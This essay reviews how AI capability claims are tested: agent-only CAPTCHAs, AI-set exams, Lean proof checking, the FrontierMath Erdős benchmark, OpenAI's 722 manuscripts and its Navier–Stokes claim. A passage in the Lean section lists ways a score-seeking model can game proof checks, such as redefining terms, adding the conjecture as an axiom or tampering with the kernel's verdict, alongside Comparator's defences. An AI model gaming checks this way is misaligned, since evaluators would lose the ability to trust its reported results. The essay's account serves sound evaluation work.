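*ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test to keep both people and simple scripts out of websites meant only for AI agents, such as the social network Moltbook. Earlier tests for such sites asked visitors to compute hashes or list prime numbers, which a ten-line script can do. The new test generates a scenario from a random seed. The visitor has to read it, work out which web addresses to call in which order, and use information from earlier rounds. A script can't understand the scenario,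 and the time limit, though far longer than an AI needs, is far too short for a person to read and act.

The researchers tried this on real agents but simulated the people with models of human cognition. Letting volunteers try to cheat would be more convincing.

A person can also pass by running their own agent. That is fine for a website that wants agents as visitors, but it means that passing isn't evidence of an exceptional mind. Time limits serve the narrower purpose of ruling out human help during a test. They can't rule out help that people gave beforehand, and a fast answer may still be shallow.

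### An exam set by the machine

In February 2026, *Measuring ASI*, a post on the blog 12 Grams of Carbon, proposed having an AI write an exam for humanity. People can only set exams about things that people know, so they will run out of questions for an AI that is far smarter than they are. In the proposed exam, human experts must be unable to answer the questions, even with tools. The AI must have the answers, and people must be able to verify them easily once they see them. The author wrote that any AI that can do this is obviously superintelligent.

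He tried the idea on two models, and both began by saying that they were not superintelligent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro said it had a 20-word sentence in mind and gave three clues: the first letters of the words, the total Scrabble value, and the sum of the character codes that computers use for text, which it gave as 14,048. Gemini had written the sentence itself and could calculate the clues from it, so this is the factoring loophole again. The sum is also wrong, because the sentence begins with "Many" and Gemini counted the capital M (code 77) as a lowercase m (code 109). The correct sum is 14,016.

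Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words that it said it had chosen by a precise rule. When writing the answer key, it suggested that the consonants in each word were in alphabetical order, but then noticed that "anchor" breaks this rule. It wrote that it couldn't be trusted to provide its own answer key. Another of its questions required a count over the first 200 prime numbers, which a person could get from a short program.

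After these attempts, the author added a fourth requirement, that the AI must be able to solve its own exam without the answer key. A reader similarly suggested that a fresh copy of the AI, or a different AI, should be able to solve it. He gave the example of factoring a 617-digit number and wrote out a check that multiplies the two proposed factors and compares the result with the original. As written, the check would accept 1 and the number itself, so it doesn't test everything the question asks for.

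The fourth requirement closes the loophole, but it also makes the exam unnecessary for problems like factoring. If a fresh copy of the AI can factor a number it has never seen, the examiner might as well pick one at random.

Without that requirement, people who are not superintelligent can pass too. For example, the mathematicians behind First Proof wrote ten questions whose answers only they had. *Measuring ASI* also suggests a better kind of question, an unproved mathematical conjecture, because it existed before the claimant did and nobody has hidden an answer in it.

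### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of such questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, lists 1,217 of them on his website, and 652 were still open in August 2026. AI companies have used these problems for demonstrations. In one of the first, in October 2025, an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Bloom had missed those papers, and his website listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution.

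A claimed solution to an open problem can fail because the proof is wrong or because someone else had already solved the problem. Computers can now check whether a proof is right. A mathematician or a model can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks that every step follows from the axioms, so the reader doesn't have to trust the author or even understand the proof.

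Someone who uses Lean to check a proof still has to understand the theorem. Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number *n* above 2, the fraction 4/*n* is the sum of three different fractions with 1 on top. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. If someone types this conjecture into Lean and forgets to specify that the divisions give fractions, Lean treats them as whole-number divisions and rounds each result down. For *n* above 4, both 4/*n* and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 then become zero, so the "conjecture" has a proof of a few lines. Lean would accept that proof because it is correct for the statement as typed.

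*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier project in which an AI agent settled nine Lean statements based on seven Erdős problems. But only four of those problems were unambiguously solved. One of the others asks about the "density" of a set of numbers, which can mean several things. The agent disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and it is still open for a third.

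A model that wants a high score can also cheat, in ways such as these:

- It proves a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture.
- It redefines a word in the conjecture, so that "prime", say, means any odd number.
- It adds the conjecture to the axioms and then derives it in one step.
- It switches off the kernel's checks, or uses code that runs during the check to tamper with the verdict.

Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean, guards against all of these. It checks that the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on match the examiner's own copy, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It also runs the whole proof through the kernel again in an isolated environment. The examiner still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Lean surely has bugs, but that they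 should let false proofs through only very rarely.

A proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem is new or worth proving. In August 2026 OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing open problems, with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that none of the ten had been peer reviewed, and that mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem.

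### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

The phrase "a selection" is also a reason for caution, because readers don't know how many problems the model failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Companies also rarely disclose how much computing they used or how much their mathematicians helped.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, was designed to fix this. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, picking ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It worked without human help or internet access, but had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and the proof had to pass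 Comparator's check.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different software, and the model solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
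| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Problem 1 is about how small the largest number in a set of whole numbers can be if every selection from the set must have a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and the largest is half of 2^4. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that for a set of *n* numbers, the largest can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small. It first did so in the official run, but Epoch AI had been calculating its costs at an older model's prices. At GPT-6 Astra's real prices the solution cost $405, so it doesn't count towards the score.

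So the claim that it solved five problems is true, but it means something different from the official score of two. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the official run. It tried 56 of the other 63 conjectures two to five times each and failed every time.

Two successes out of 68 are compatible with a true success rate between 0.4% and 10% on similar problems. A score of two against zero is also weak evidence, by itself, that GPT-6 Astra is better than any one of its rivals. If two models were equally good and had two successes between them, one of them would get both about half the time.

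The repeated attempts are more convincing than the official run, which singled out problems 74 and 126. Not counting that run, GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 five more times and problem 126 three more times, each time for less than $300. The other four models each tried both problems once and failed. If the choice of model made no difference, the chance that all of these successes would go to GPT-6 Astra would be about 1 in 4,400. Some of its extra attempts used different software, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

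A model that finds a proof can still fail this test if it can't write the proof in Lean. In May, an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

Future models may also be trained on solutions to some of these problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Epoch AI plans to compare such models only on the problems that were still open when their training data ended.

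### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Many of those 17 solutions come from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of related results. In September it had said that an unreleased model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but not which ones. Publishing a hash of each proof then would at least have let others check later that OpenAI already had it.

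The release answers some of Tao's complaints. OpenAI said it gave the model about 4,000 problems, which implies a rough success rate of 9% if each family settled one problem. That rate counts partial solutions, and the model may have solved other problems too, because IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI also disclosed the computing it used, which averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. It didn't publish the prompts, although an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to do so, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

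Most results came from one fixed procedure, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions two exceptions, both among the most striking claims. One is a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture. The other concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the most famous open problem in mathematics, and people edited its write-up for readability. The three-hour average does not indicate how much effort went into these two results.

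About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, and it revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements and citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI found these faults in its own audit and that a company representative said about half of the results had been released without full verification. Seventeen faulty manuscripts out of 722 is a small share, but OpenAI found them within a day, and outside experts need months to check a major result. The advisory panel has not endorsed the results.

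FrontierMath Erdős may be the best outside evidence for the release. Bloom chose his 68 problems before OpenAI published its solutions, so nobody can accuse OpenAI of picking easy problems and calling them important afterwards. The comparison still isn't a controlled test, because OpenAI ran the model itself.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI made its most famous claim a month earlier, on 8 September, when its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that a smooth fluid flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite at some moment. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million to anyone who settles whether such a breakdown can happen.

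The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had the model try all six unsolved Millennium problems and didn't expect it to solve any. As many as 10,000 copies worked on Navier–Stokes at once and produced a proof after about 88 hours. The Lean version took another 17 hours. The computing cost millions of dollars.

The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two say that flows always stay smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. The other two, C and D, say that a smooth flow can break down under some smooth force. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI says it proved C and D. In its proof, the fluid starts at rest and a force drives it, a condition that the summary "AI proves that fluids can blow up" leaves out. Such a proof would settle the prize question as the institute posed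 it, but it would leave open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result, which still faced further scrutiny. The main remaining task is to confirm that the Lean statement matches C and D. This takes more care than it would for a problem about whole numbers, because the statement has to define smoothness, forces and energy correctly. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted in September that the institute had not accepted the proof, and in October Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* still called it a proposed solution. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

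### Open in the journals, half-solved in the drafts

Even if the proof is correct, the model may have had help from people who didn't know they were helping. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked for almost a year on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee acting in a personal capacity. They put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) dates their breakthrough to 15 August. OpenAI says it heard on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it launched its own effort in response.

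Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on their Codex sessions. He was told it hadn't looked up user data, but says he got no answer about training. He stressed that he was making no accusation. OpenAI has since said neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It also said it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher Buckmaster named in his statement, called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

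There are good reasons to doubt that the model simply copied. Buckmaster and Alpöge's results concern the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The Navier–Stokes equations include friction, which tends to smooth a flow out and so makes a breakdown harder to produce. Nobody has suggested that the drafts contained a proof for that case. But a draft can reveal an approach without containing the proof. Buckmaster had learned that OpenAI's team was using an approach similar to his, though two groups can arrive at the same approach independently, especially if they have read the same papers.

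A Lean check can't show where the idea came from, only whether the proof is valid. Similarly, in the betting cases involving inside information, the size of the profit didn't show what the trader knew. OpenAI could test the explanation by training a copy of the model without the pair's sessions and giving it the same problem, but that would be expensive, and outsiders would have to trust the result. Publishing the agents' full transcripts would be cheaper and would show whether they tried other approaches first or went straight to the one in the drafts.

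Many mathematicians now work out their unpublished ideas in conversation with AI companies' models, and those conversations could end up in training data. This weakens the usual argument for testing AI on open problems, which is that a model can't have memorised a solution nobody has published. A company that wants credit for solving open problems should keep such conversations out of its training data and have an outside auditor confirm that it did.
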